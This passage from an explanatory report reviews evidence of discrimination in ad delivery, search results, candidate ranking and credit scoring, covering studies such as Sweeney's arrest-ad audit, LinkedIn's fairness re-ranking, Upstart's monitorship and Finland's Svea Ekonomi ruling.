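It is unclear whether VRS continued after court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* was last updated in January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report it lists is from December 2024. *Into the Unknown*, a paper for a conference held on June 25–28, 2026, describes VRS as in use for housing, job and credit ads, but it was written before oversight was due to end.

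The deadline matters most for housing ads, the only category with binding targets and an outside reviewer. If nobody extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet those targets or submit to the reviews, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it. For job and credit ads, VRS was voluntary from the start, so Meta could have weakened or withdrawn it at any time.

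## Search engines: ads beside names and the people shown in results

The best-known evidence of discrimination by search engines concerns the arrest ads that Sweeney found beside people's names.

### Arrest ads beside names

To test whether these ads varied with race, Sweeney needed the names of real people. She started with 63 first names, nearly all of which earlier researchers had found to be much more common among either black or white babies. She then searched for people with those names, for example by entering "Ebony PhD" into Google. This gave her 2,184 full names, 835 with a black-identifying first name and 1,349 with a white-identifying one. As a check, she looked at the photographs she could find of these people. Of those for black-identifying names, 88% showed black people, and of those for white-identifying names, 96% showed white people.

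In September and October 2012 she searched for each name once on google.com and once on the news site reuters.com, which also carried Google's ads. Most of the ads offered public records about the person, but only one company, Instant Checkmate, used the word "arrest".

| Website | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
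| reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if race made no difference. The statistic was 14.32 for Reuters (p < 0.001) and 7.71 for Google (p < 0.01). The test treats every ad as independent, but some first names drew mostly one kind of ad, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence a little. Some names went against the pattern. On Reuters, 81% of the ads shown for people named Dustin, a white-identifying name, mentioned an arrest.

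The gap on google.com was much larger than the percentages suggest, because Instant Checkmate's ads rarely appeared there beside white-identifying names. With one ad counted per name, ads suggesting an arrest appeared for 40% of the black-identifying names and 4% of the white-identifying ones. Instant Checkmate ads appeared there for 30 of the 36 people named Tyrone, but for none of the 67 named Amy or the 80 named Katelyn.

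Two gaps need explaining, one in how often the company's ads appeared and the other in how often those ads mentioned an arrest. Sweeney left open whether the cause was the advertiser's choice of texts, viewers' clicks or the way Google stored ads for quick delivery.

### Slower learning about rarer names

In *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) looked for the cause by buying Google ads themselves. They combined Sweeney's first names with 14 common surnames, dropped three combinations that belonged to well-known people, and advertised on searches for the remaining 865 names. The campaigns ran for six weeks in 2019, all with the same ad about federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 per click.

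| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average impressions per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns that Google had given a quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

People clicked the ad about equally often beside black and white names, but Google was twice as likely to keep running it beside black names. Google may stop showing an ad with a low quality score, which depends partly on how often people click on the ad, but it needs some impressions before it can calculate the score. This ad drew few clicks, and all its scores were low. People searched for the white names more often, so Google had enough impressions to score the ad sooner and withdrew it from more of those names.

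The number of searches explained most of the difference. Before adjustment, black-name campaigns were 11 percentage points more likely to remain eligible. After Lambrecht and Tucker allowed for searches and impressions, the gap fell below 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Competition from other advertisers also explained part of it. Google estimated that an advertiser would have to bid $12.15 to reach the first page for a white name and $11.21 for a black one, and allowing for these estimates reduced the gap from about 10 points to 6.5.

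Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the effect with a group of 300 black people and a group of 3,000 white people. Suppose that Google needs 100 trial showings in each group to learn that an ad is unwelcome, and that each showing reaches a different person:

share of the group that sees the ad = trial showings / size of the group

The ad reaches 100 of the 300 people in the black group, or a third, and 100 of the 3,000 in the white group, or about 3%. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that fairness concerns the risk to each member, which is ten times as high in the smaller group, though one could argue that the groups fared equally because the same number of people see the ad in each. Likewise, if people search for one name 300 times and another 3,000 times, the trial ad appears beside a third of the searches for the rarer name and about 3% of those for the other.

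Google could shorten the trial for rare names by pooling what it learns about the same ad across campaigns. An ad that had failed beside common names would then not need a separate trial beside each rare one.

Slow learning does not always harm the smaller group. In a second experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information about employment law to people who searched for "discrimination" together with the name of a religious group. Within a day, Google had given the ad a low quality score for "Jewish" after 18 impressions and for "Muslim" after 20. The ad remained eligible for "Hindu", "Buddhist" and "Mormon", which had no recorded impressions. This useful ad therefore disappeared first for the groups whose members were searching for help. With so few impressions, however, one or two more clicks might have changed the outcome.

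This mechanism could help explain why Instant Checkmate's ads appeared so much more often beside black-identifying names on google.com. It is also consistent with the absence of ads for common names such as Amy. But it applies only to ads that Google eventually rejects, and Instant Checkmate's ads seem to have been successful, since they took the top position in 49% of the Reuters searches that produced any ads.

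The experiment is weaker evidence about why the ads mentioned arrests, because Lambrecht and Tucker used a single text. Slow learning could have contributed if viewers everywhere preferred the neutral texts. Google would then have moved away from the arrest texts sooner for common names, while still showing the original mixture of texts for the rarer, mostly black names. Nobody has tested this, and Lambrecht and Tucker accept that a deliberate policy by the advertiser could also have contributed.

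### The people shown in image results

Search results can also misrepresent a whole group. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the communication scholar Safiya Noble argued that Google's results reflect commercial interests and existing racism and sexism, although many users treat them as neutral information. Her best-known example was a 2011 search for "black girls" that returned pornography among the top results.

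The main criticism of Noble's argument is that it relies on selected searches made at particular times. Google had changed the results for "black girls" years before the book came out. A screenshot can show that a degrading result appeared, but not how common such results are or how much Google's ranking contributed, as opposed to the pages available to rank or other users' clicks.

Other researchers have counted the people in large sets of results. In 2015 Kay and colleagues compared Google's images for occupations with US employment figures and found that the images reinforced gender stereotypes and tended to make the minority sex look less professional. In 2022 Vlasceanu and Amodio searched for "person" in the main languages of many countries and found that men dominated the images more in countries with greater gender inequality. In 2024 a team led by Douglas Guilbeault compared text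 and image searches for occupations and concluded that images were more likely than text to strengthen gender bias.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos to test whether online images also distort age. The data included 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker", and human coders judged the sex and age of the people in them. Women looked younger than men on average, even in searches for "female doctor" or "male doctor".

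Coders might judge women to be younger than they are, so the researchers also examined images of celebrities whose birth dates were public. In 149,889 Google images, the women were on average 5.35 years younger than the men. Coder error therefore can't be the only cause of the age gap, but the gap among celebrities may reflect the entertainment industry more than search engines.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared ages in Google's images with those in the US census, which showed no clear difference between the ages of working men and women. They matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, then compared ages by industry because no census data gave both age and sex for each occupation. In sales, service and production, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but men were older in Google's images. The gap in the images was larger for occupations with higher status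 and pay, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

The researchers ran an experiment with 459 Americans to test whether such images change beliefs. Half searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people who do that work. The others searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates. People who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

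Participants chose their own pictures, so part of the 5.46-year gap may reflect what they already believed. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female put its average age 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. After adjusting for differences between participants and between occupations, the researchers found that searching for images widened this difference by 0.84 years. This increase is a better estimate of the images' effect than the full 5.46 years.

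The evidence on hiring is less direct. Participants in the control group, who had not seen any pictures of the occupations, recommended hiring younger people for occupations they associated with women. The correlation between an occupation's association with men and its ideal hiring age was 0.58. This result describes a preference that people already held and does not show that Google caused it.

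### Three ways to judge the same results

A 2026 audit was more favourable to Google. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova searched for images of people in 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. They entered the name of each chamber and the word "person" in the country's main language, then used software to classify the sex of everyone in the first 75 images.

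In Google's results, women made up 29.2% of the people in images of lower or single chambers and 28.1% in images of upper chambers. They held 26.7% of the world's parliamentary seats. The results did not differ significantly from women's real share for 43 of the 84 chambers, but showed too few women for 20 and too many for 21. The 20 included the US Senate, where the results understated women's share by 5.8 percentage points.

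The match is looser than these averages suggest, because Google's errors for individual chambers largely cancel out across countries. Just over half of the chambers showed no significant difference between women's real share and their share of the images, but some of those samples may have been too small to detect one. For lower chambers, the correlation between the two shares was 0.38, so the real share accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the images. In a larger 2024 audit of 152,098 images from 11 countries, each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with half a point more women in the images.

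Whether these results count as biased depends on the baseline:

| Result | Compared with reality | Compared with equality | Judged without a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are 29.2% of the people in images of lower chambers | About right on average | 20.8 points too low | Depends on how the images portray them |
| Women look younger than men in images of occupations | Distorted, since the census shows no clear age gap | Unequal | Depends on whether they look less experienced |
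| Pornography ranks high for "black girls" | No useful comparison | No useful comparison | Degrading, however often it happens |

The finding on age is harder to dismiss than the one on legislatures, because it counts as bias whether search results should describe the world or avoid reinforcing inequality. For legislatures, 29% women is acceptable by the first standard but not by the second, since a real share can itself result from past discrimination. However, results in which half the senators are women could suggest that women's exclusion from politics has ended.

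Rohrbach and colleagues tested how such pages affect voters by showing 607 people in the United States and Britain mock search results for the lower chamber of their own legislature. Half saw equal numbers of men and women, and the other half saw nine men for every woman. People who saw the male-dominated page underestimated women's real share by an average of 10.9 percentage points, while the average error after the balanced page was 0.09 percentage points. In a statistical model, lower estimates were associated with a belief that women were less likely to win elections, but the effect was small, at 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

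The male-dominated page was far more lopsided than Google's actual results, so the experiment shows how a search engine could affect people's beliefs but doesn't measure how Google affects them. None of the pages showed the real share of women, so we cannot tell whether accurate or balanced results would leave voters better informed.

### The ranking of job candidates

A low rank in a recruiting site's results can keep a candidate from getting a job. *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues, compared the ranks of men and women on three US sites where recruiters search for résumés. The researchers searched for 35 job titles in 20 cities and inferred each candidate's sex from the first name. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible qualifications. In controlled tests, however, the sites did not appear to use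 inferred sex as an input. If they did not, the gap must have come from something correlated with sex, perhaps including qualifications that the researchers could not see.

The effect of a gap in rank depends on how far down the list recruiters read. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) reanalysed Chen and colleagues' data for one of the sites, assuming that recruiters look at between a tenth and half of a list on average. Women could make up half of a list of 200 and still get little attention if most of them appeared after the first page.

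LinkedIn tries to prevent this by re-ranking results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), who worked for the company, describe the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. LinkedIn first finds everyone who meets a recruiter's criteria and calculates the share of men and women among them. It then aims to give each sex about that share of the results, however far down the recruiter reads. For a group with share p, the first k results must include at least p × k members, rounded down, and should include no more than p × k, rounded up.

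Suppose that 40% of the qualified candidates are women. The software fills the list one place at a time:

1. If either sex is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate of either sex, provided that sex has not reached its maximum.

At least one woman must appear in the first three places, since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The first five places must hold exactly two women and three men. A woman can move ahead of a man with a higher score, but candidates of the same sex keep their original order.

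LinkedIn measured the result with a formula it calls skew, which differs from the skew in ad audiences discussed earlier:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k results / group's share of qualified candidates)

A skew of zero means the shares match. If women are 40% of the qualified candidates and 20% of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. For each search, LinkedIn recorded the lower of the men's and women's skews and called it MinSkew.

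In 2018 the company tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received re-ranked results:

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for both sexes throughout | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the less favoured sex had about 77% of its expected share of the top 100, and a MinSkew of −0.011 means that it had about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiters.

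The re-ranking uses the pool of qualified candidates as its baseline, rather than the workforce or an equal split. If a recruiter's criteria exclude more women than men, the re-ranking preserves that imbalance, much as Meta's VRS preserves an imbalance in an advertiser's chosen audience.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested LinkedIn's results in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in New York, using a cheaper version of the recruiting tool. They inferred sex mainly from first names, and their labels matched a manual check 95% of the time.

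In searches based on real job postings, women nearly always had less than their expected share of the first 25 places. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 100th place. Some narrowing is inevitable as more of the list is included, because the first 100 people in a list of 111 can hardly differ much from the full list. But a working version of LinkedIn's rule should also have kept the first 25 within one person of the target.

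Behzad and colleagues also calculated MinSkew for 12 searches in which they could see at least 99% of the candidates. It was significantly below LinkedIn's published −0.011 at the 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th places. MinSkew can never be above zero, so random departures from the target in either direction lower it. Women consistently had too few places, which is stronger evidence than the low MinSkew.

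Women's positions in the results were also less stable, so a recruiter who repeated a search the next day would have been less likely to find the same woman again than the same man. When the researchers repeated searches over five days, the proportion of women who dropped out of the top 25 or top 50 was about 7 percentage points higher than the proportion of men.

These results cast doubt on whether the method still works as LinkedIn described it in 2019, though the company may have changed its system since. The audit covered only candidates within three connections of the researchers' account, so LinkedIn might be balancing a larger list that an outsider cannot see in full.

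### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now use a language model to score résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared otherwise identical résumés with and without names. A model labelled Gemini-fast in the study scored an underqualified candidate lower with a black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Another, labelled Claude-fast, scored a well-qualified candidate higher when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name. Comparing groups only with each other, without the nameless baseline, could have missed these effects because the names of every group moved the score in the same direction.

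*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gives each résumé 12 versions that vary by race and sex, and ranks them by the salary that a model estimates. The average version must rank above exactly half of the others, so the ranking can show which groups do better but not by how much. Because no version is nameless, the ranking would not change if every name lowered the estimate by $2,000.

Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, score nearly 40,000 résumés that it had written itself in June 2024. Older applicants received higher scores, and each added year raised men's scores slightly more than women's. The difference was 0.04 points per year on a 100-point scale, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. A gap of about one point would matter mainly where an employer interviews only the top few applicants.

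### Results that depend on who is searching

In all of these studies, the possible harm falls on the person who appears in the results. A search engine can also treat its users differently from one another. Datta, Tschantz and Datta, for example, found that Google accounts set to female received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. This is harder for the person affected to detect, because a woman who sees only her own results does not know what a man would have seen, whereas anyone can look up a name and see an arrest ad.

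Audits of the people shown in search results usually try to remove the searcher's influence. Sweeney cleared the browser's stored data before each search, and Rohrbach and colleagues used a clean browser. Their 2024 audit also ran every search from 20 simulated users in each of 11 locations, so that random variation would not be mistaken for bias. Because they used a clean browser, their findings do not establish whether Google shows different politicians to men and women.

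Chatbots make this question more pressing, because people often tell them about themselves while asking for help. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) tested whether job advice changes with the user's sex. The researchers gave a model profiles of Italian graduates with similar backgrounds, stating whether each was male or female, and asked it to suggest a job title, an industry and adjectives describing the person. Sex had no statistically significant effect on job titles (p = 0.27) or industries (p = 0.38), but it did affect the adjectives (p = 0.002).

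Finding no significant differences does not prove that men and women received equally good suggestions, but the result suggests that testing only the recommended jobs could miss a difference in how the model describes people. Those descriptions matter if the user copies them into an application.

An applicant's name alone can change the résumé a chatbot writes. Before scoring the résumés, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write most of them for named applicants in 54 occupations. They matched the men's and women's names for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, and repeated each request 20 times because ChatGPT's answers vary. On average, the women's résumés described people who were 1.6 years younger than those in the men's résumés, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience.

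The researchers designed this experiment to test how ChatGPT represents applicants, but it also applies to someone who asks for help with their own résumé. ChatGPT had to invent the work history in the experiment, whereas a real user would normally supply one. The effect should be larger when a user asks for a first draft with few details than when the user gives exact dates and jobs.

Neither test varied the user's dialect. Dialect is harder to leave out than a name, since it can show in the wording of every question. To isolate its effect, an auditor would have to write each question in two dialects without changing its meaning, then run both versions many times. For an AI search engine, the auditor would also have to check which sources it retrieves, because a change of wording can bring up different pages even if the system infers nothing about the user.

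## Credit scoring: which data stand in for protected traits

A credit score is a lender's estimate of how likely a person is to default. A higher score usually means a lower risk, and the lender sets cut-offs that determine who gets a loan, how much they can borrow and what they pay for it.

### From a score to a loan

Suppose a lender adds up points for four facts about each applicant and converts the total into a probability:

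odds of repayment = 19 × 2^((score − 600) / 40)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + odds of repayment)

At 600 points, 19 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so the probability of default is 5%. Every 40 extra points double the odds of repayment. Two applicants with identical finances went to different colleges:

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | 250 | 250 |
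| Debts equal to a fifth of income | 200 | 200 |
| Income of $50,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Default rate among the college's former students | 40 (rate: 3%) | 0 (rate: 12%) |
| Score | 640 | 600 |
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 5% |

The lender charges 8% interest to applicants who score 620 or more and 12% to those who score 580 to 619, and rejects anyone below 580. Both applicants get a loan, but the second pays about $1,180 more in interest on $10,000 over five years. If both earned less and scored 30 points lower, the first would pay 12% and the second would get no loan.

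The 40-point gap comes entirely from how other people repaid their loans. The college's default rate may still make the lender's predictions more accurate on average. But if black students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the variable will lower black applicants' scores more often than white applicants', including the scores of people who would have repaid.

### Where people spend money

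An early case concerned the places where people used a credit card. CompuCredit, a US company that marketed cards to people with poor credit records, offered one with a limit of "up to $3,250". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), filed by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, CompuCredit withheld half of the limit until the fourth month. In the meantime it ran a "behavioral" scoring model that could cut the limit if customers used the card for certain purposes. These included cash advances, which its own advertising had promoted, and payments to:

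- marriage counsellors and personal counsellors
- bars, nightclubs and pool halls
- pawnshops and massage parlours
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- direct marketing companies

In some cases CompuCredit cut the limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it.

The FTC alleged that CompuCredit deceived customers by not properly telling them about the model, but it did not allege discrimination. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 for at least $114 million in redress (FTC, 2008). That sum also covered hidden fees and a misleading debt-transfer card, so it does not measure the harm from the scoring.

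The list still shows how a purchase could stand in for a protected trait. US credit law protects marital status, and people who pay a marriage counsellor are mostly married. If these payments predict default because some of the couples divorce and divorce strains their finances, the model penalises customers for something closely tied to marital status. Retreading tyres costs less than buying new ones, so paying for it is probably more closely tied to income, which the law does not protect. Nobody outside the company tested whether the model lowered limits more for any protected group.

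### Where people went to college

Real lenders have used an applicant's college much as the scorecard above does. In 2007 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, investigated a large student lender and found that the applicant's college alone could change the interest rate by up to six percentage points. *Educational Redlining* (2020), a report by the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center, recounts this history and describes the group's own tests of two lenders.

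One was Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess borrowers for its partner lenders. The group used Upstart's public rate tool to get quotes for refinancing $30,000 of student debt. The imaginary applicants differed only in which college they had attended. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a bachelor's degree, a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings.

| College | Annual rate | Upfront fee | Total repaid over five years |
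|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University, a historically black university | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. The fee comes out of the $30,000, so the Howard graduate would also have $729 less to put towards the old debt. Over three years the gap in repayments was only $583.

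Because the other inputs stayed the same, the college must have caused the measured difference between the Howard and NYU quotes. A white Howard graduate with the same finances would presumably have received the same quote, so the difference is not a direct effect of race. The choice of NYU makes the result harder to interpret, because NYU is highly selective and Upstart at the time grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Comparing Howard with a mostly white college with similar test scores would have shown whether Upstart treated historically black colleges differently from comparable ones. Upstart disputed the findings.

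The group's other test, of Wells Fargo, is weaker. It found that a $10,000 loan would cost a community college student $1,134 more than it would cost a student at a four-year college, but it used the midpoint of each product's advertised range of rates, not a quote for a particular person. Attending a community college is also a weak proxy for being black, since the group reports that 44% of black students and 39% of white students attend public two-year colleges. The share is higher for Latino students, at 56%.

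### Three years inside Upstart's model

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test Upstart's model with internal access. The firm took its measurements under a voluntary agreement and stated in 2021 that it was drawing no legal conclusions from them.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that, before the testing began, Upstart had dropped admission test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. Upstart also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions so that their average matched that of other colleges. Suppose graduates earn $50,000 on average across minority-serving colleges and $60,000 across the rest. A minority-serving college whose graduates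 earn $55,000 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart would treat it like another college whose graduates earn $66,000.

The adjustment applied only to schools where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. Howard would qualify, since about 89% of its students were black. At New Mexico State, the largest group made up about 59%, so its graduates would get no adjustment.

Relman Colfax then looked for "close proxies", meaning variables that predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. It found no good evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, although some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. Prince and Schwarcz propose a broader test, under which a variable counts as a proxy if its link to the trait explains even part of its predictive power. The firm tested variables one at a time and acknowledged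 that its method would not detect a proxy that the model formed by combining several.

In its 2022 report, Relman Colfax found statistically and practically significant differences in approval rates between black and non-Hispanic white applicants. The usual measure divides the approval rate for black applicants by the rate for white applicants, and the firm treated any ratio below 0.90 as practically significant. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants, for example, it would have to approve at least 45% of black applicants to avoid falling below that threshold. In a statement quoted by National Mortgage News, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" produced by decades of racial inequity.

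Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the firm's threshold. The joint announcement at the end of the work (Upstart, 2024) simplified this to a finding of no pricing disparities.

Relman Colfax found an alternative model that would have narrowed the approval gap with slightly less accurate predictions, but it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, but its real performance could plausibly be anywhere between 78 and 82, and the alternative scores 79. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because 79 falls within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same applicants. That comparison might show that the alternative is worse by 1 point, give or take 0.3, and Upstart would then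 reject it.

Upstart's method tests whether a loss of accuracy is real, while Relman Colfax's is meant to judge whether the loss would matter in practice. Under Relman Colfax's method, a lender with little data would have a wide range and might have to accept a large loss. Upstart's method has a more serious weakness. Developers tune the existing model to score as highly as possible on the chosen measure, so nearly every alternative will do at least slightly worse, and a lender that rejects any real loss will almost never change its model. In this case, the alternative predicted default practically as well as the existing model. Relman Colfax noticed a difference only when it also considered how well the models predicted early repayment, which reduces the interest that investors earn.

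Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search for alternatives, but it planned to use its newest method for reducing gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs.

### The Earnest settlement

Earnest, a US student lender, used almost exactly the variable in the scorecard. The model for its refinancing loans, which it launched in 2015, included the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default, as published by the US Department of Education. Regulators had already objected to the variable. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2012 that its use could raise costs disproportionately for minority borrowers, and another federal regulator later took action against Sallie Mae Bank for using it.

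According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest put applications through two rounds of screening. During screening, "knockout rules" automatically rejected anyone who failed a fixed requirement, however good their finances. Applicants who passed received a risk score, which was used to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override both recommendations, for example by offering a lower rate to someone with a job at a top law firm.

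The office made these main allegations:

- **College default rates.** The variable affected approvals and loan terms until September 2017, and it penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.
- **Immigration status.** Until June 2023, a knockout rule rejected everyone who was neither a citizen nor a holder of a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. This created a risk of discrimination by national origin.
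- **Missing tests.** Earnest never tested its models, or the effect of individual variables, for disparate impact.
- **Wrong reasons for refusal.** When staff rejected an application, they chose the reasons from a menu. Versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables that the models used, so staff picked something else.

The last allegation helps explain why people rarely discover this kind of sorting. An applicant whose college had lowered their score could have received a letter giving a different reason, so they would have had no cause to ask about the college.

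The office also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, launched in 2019, at least partly to reproduce its decisions on refinancing loans. If those included decisions from before September 2017, the model could have kept penalising the same colleges through other variables, even after Earnest deleted the default rate.

Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million and denied all the allegations, so no court has weighed the evidence. The office did not publish the size of the racial gap. The office's claim about college default rates relied on disparate impact under the US credit rules in force before a 2026 change.

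*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) said that Earnest would stop using the default rate and the immigration rule. According to the dates in the settlement, Earnest had dropped the default rate almost eight years earlier and the immigration rule two years earlier, so these terms mainly prevent it from bringing them back. The more important terms require Earnest to test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, keep records of each decision for four years and give accurate reasons for refusals. They also bar it from using a college's rank or asking applicants for access to their social media accounts, and require it to report regularly to the Attorney General's Office.

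### Sex, language, age and residence in Finland

In a Finnish case that ended in a ruling, the lender's credit score used protected traits directly instead of proxies. In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no record of missed payments and that the company did not ask about his income. His score instead depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence.

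An outside firm had calculated the score from population data, giving people points according to how common bad credit records were in each group they belonged to. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than members of the country's Swedish-speaking minority. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in 2018. It found "direct multiple discrimination", according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), and gave Svea Ekonomi six months to change its methods or pay €100,000. The company said it would appeal but never did, so the ruling is final. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates the decision to 21 March 2018, but AlgorithmWatch gives April.

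The tribunal objected that the company judged this man by the records of other men when it could have examined his own finances. It did not need to show that the statistics were wrong. Men in Finland do default more often than women, and the score may have been accurate on average. The tribunal went further on residence, holding that nobody can deduce a person's ability to pay from where they live, even with statistics. That is right about any one person but doubtful as a claim about averages, because default rates can differ between areas.

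AlgorithmWatch understands the ruling to mean that lenders may calculate a score for someone without a credit history, but may not refuse credit based on that score alone. Finland's non-discrimination ombudsman said in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that other lenders apparently used similar scores without assessing applicants individually. In 2019 the country's data protection ombudsman separately ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices, after finding that an upper age limit for credit was unacceptable because age alone does not show a person's ability to pay.

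A similar case arose in Estonia in 2026. Someone who had worked on a scoring company's model told the country's equality commissioner that the model gave women higher scores, gave some age groups lower scores and favoured people whose right of residence had no end date. The commissioner's opinion, *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), does not name the company.

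The company confirmed that some of its models used sex and age. It argued that both had a proven statistical link to missed payments, that they reduced errors in both directions, and that it only sold scores while lenders made the decisions. The commissioner answered that the scores affect who gets credit because lenders use them, and concluded that Estonian law does not allow sex in credit assessment at all. This is stricter than AlgorithmWatch's reading of the Finnish ruling, because it would exclude sex even from a score that also included a person's payment record. The commissioner's opinion is not binding, however. It also left the residence date unresolved, though that variable resembles Earnest's green-card rule and could stand in for national or ethnic origin.

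### Phones, browsing and language models

An online shop can score customers from the traces their devices leave, without asking them anything. In 2020 Berg and colleagues published a study of about 270,000 purchases from a German furniture retailer that delivered goods before customers paid. They used ten simple variables, such as the type of device, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped the email address.

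Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, these variables identified the defaulter 69.6% of the time. A conventional credit bureau score was right 68.3% of the time, and the two together were right 73.6% of the time. Since the combination did better than either alone, the digital traces contained information that the bureau score did not.

Some of that information may concern protected traits. The choice of phone or email provider varies with age and income, and Kosinski and colleagues had shown that many weak signals of this kind can together reveal race or sex. The German study measured how well the variables predict default but did not test whether they stand in for such traits.

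Device data do not always improve credit decisions. After launching the Apple Card in 2019, Goldman Sachs tried using applicants' histories of buying Apple devices, together with the payment methods they had registered with Apple. It offered this check only to people with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have rejected, and capped their credit limits at $2,500. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) records that the bank ended the trial because the data did not make its decisions more accurate. An optional second check like this cannot turn an approval into a refusal, but it can help some groups more than others, because people who could never afford Apple devices would have had little purchase history to assess.

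Language models raise a similar problem, since they can read a whole loan application. In 2024 Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several models real mortgage applications in which they had changed the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones, and charging them higher interest rates. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

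This was an experiment, not a record of actual lending. The researchers also stated each applicant's race, which a lender would normally leave out. A real application would still contain a name and address, and the tests on Florida and North Carolina voters showed that language models can often infer race from a name. A separate test that changes only the name would be needed to learn whether a model infers race unprompted while assessing a loan and then acts on it.

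### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known accusation of discrimination by a credit algorithm failed as a legal case. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

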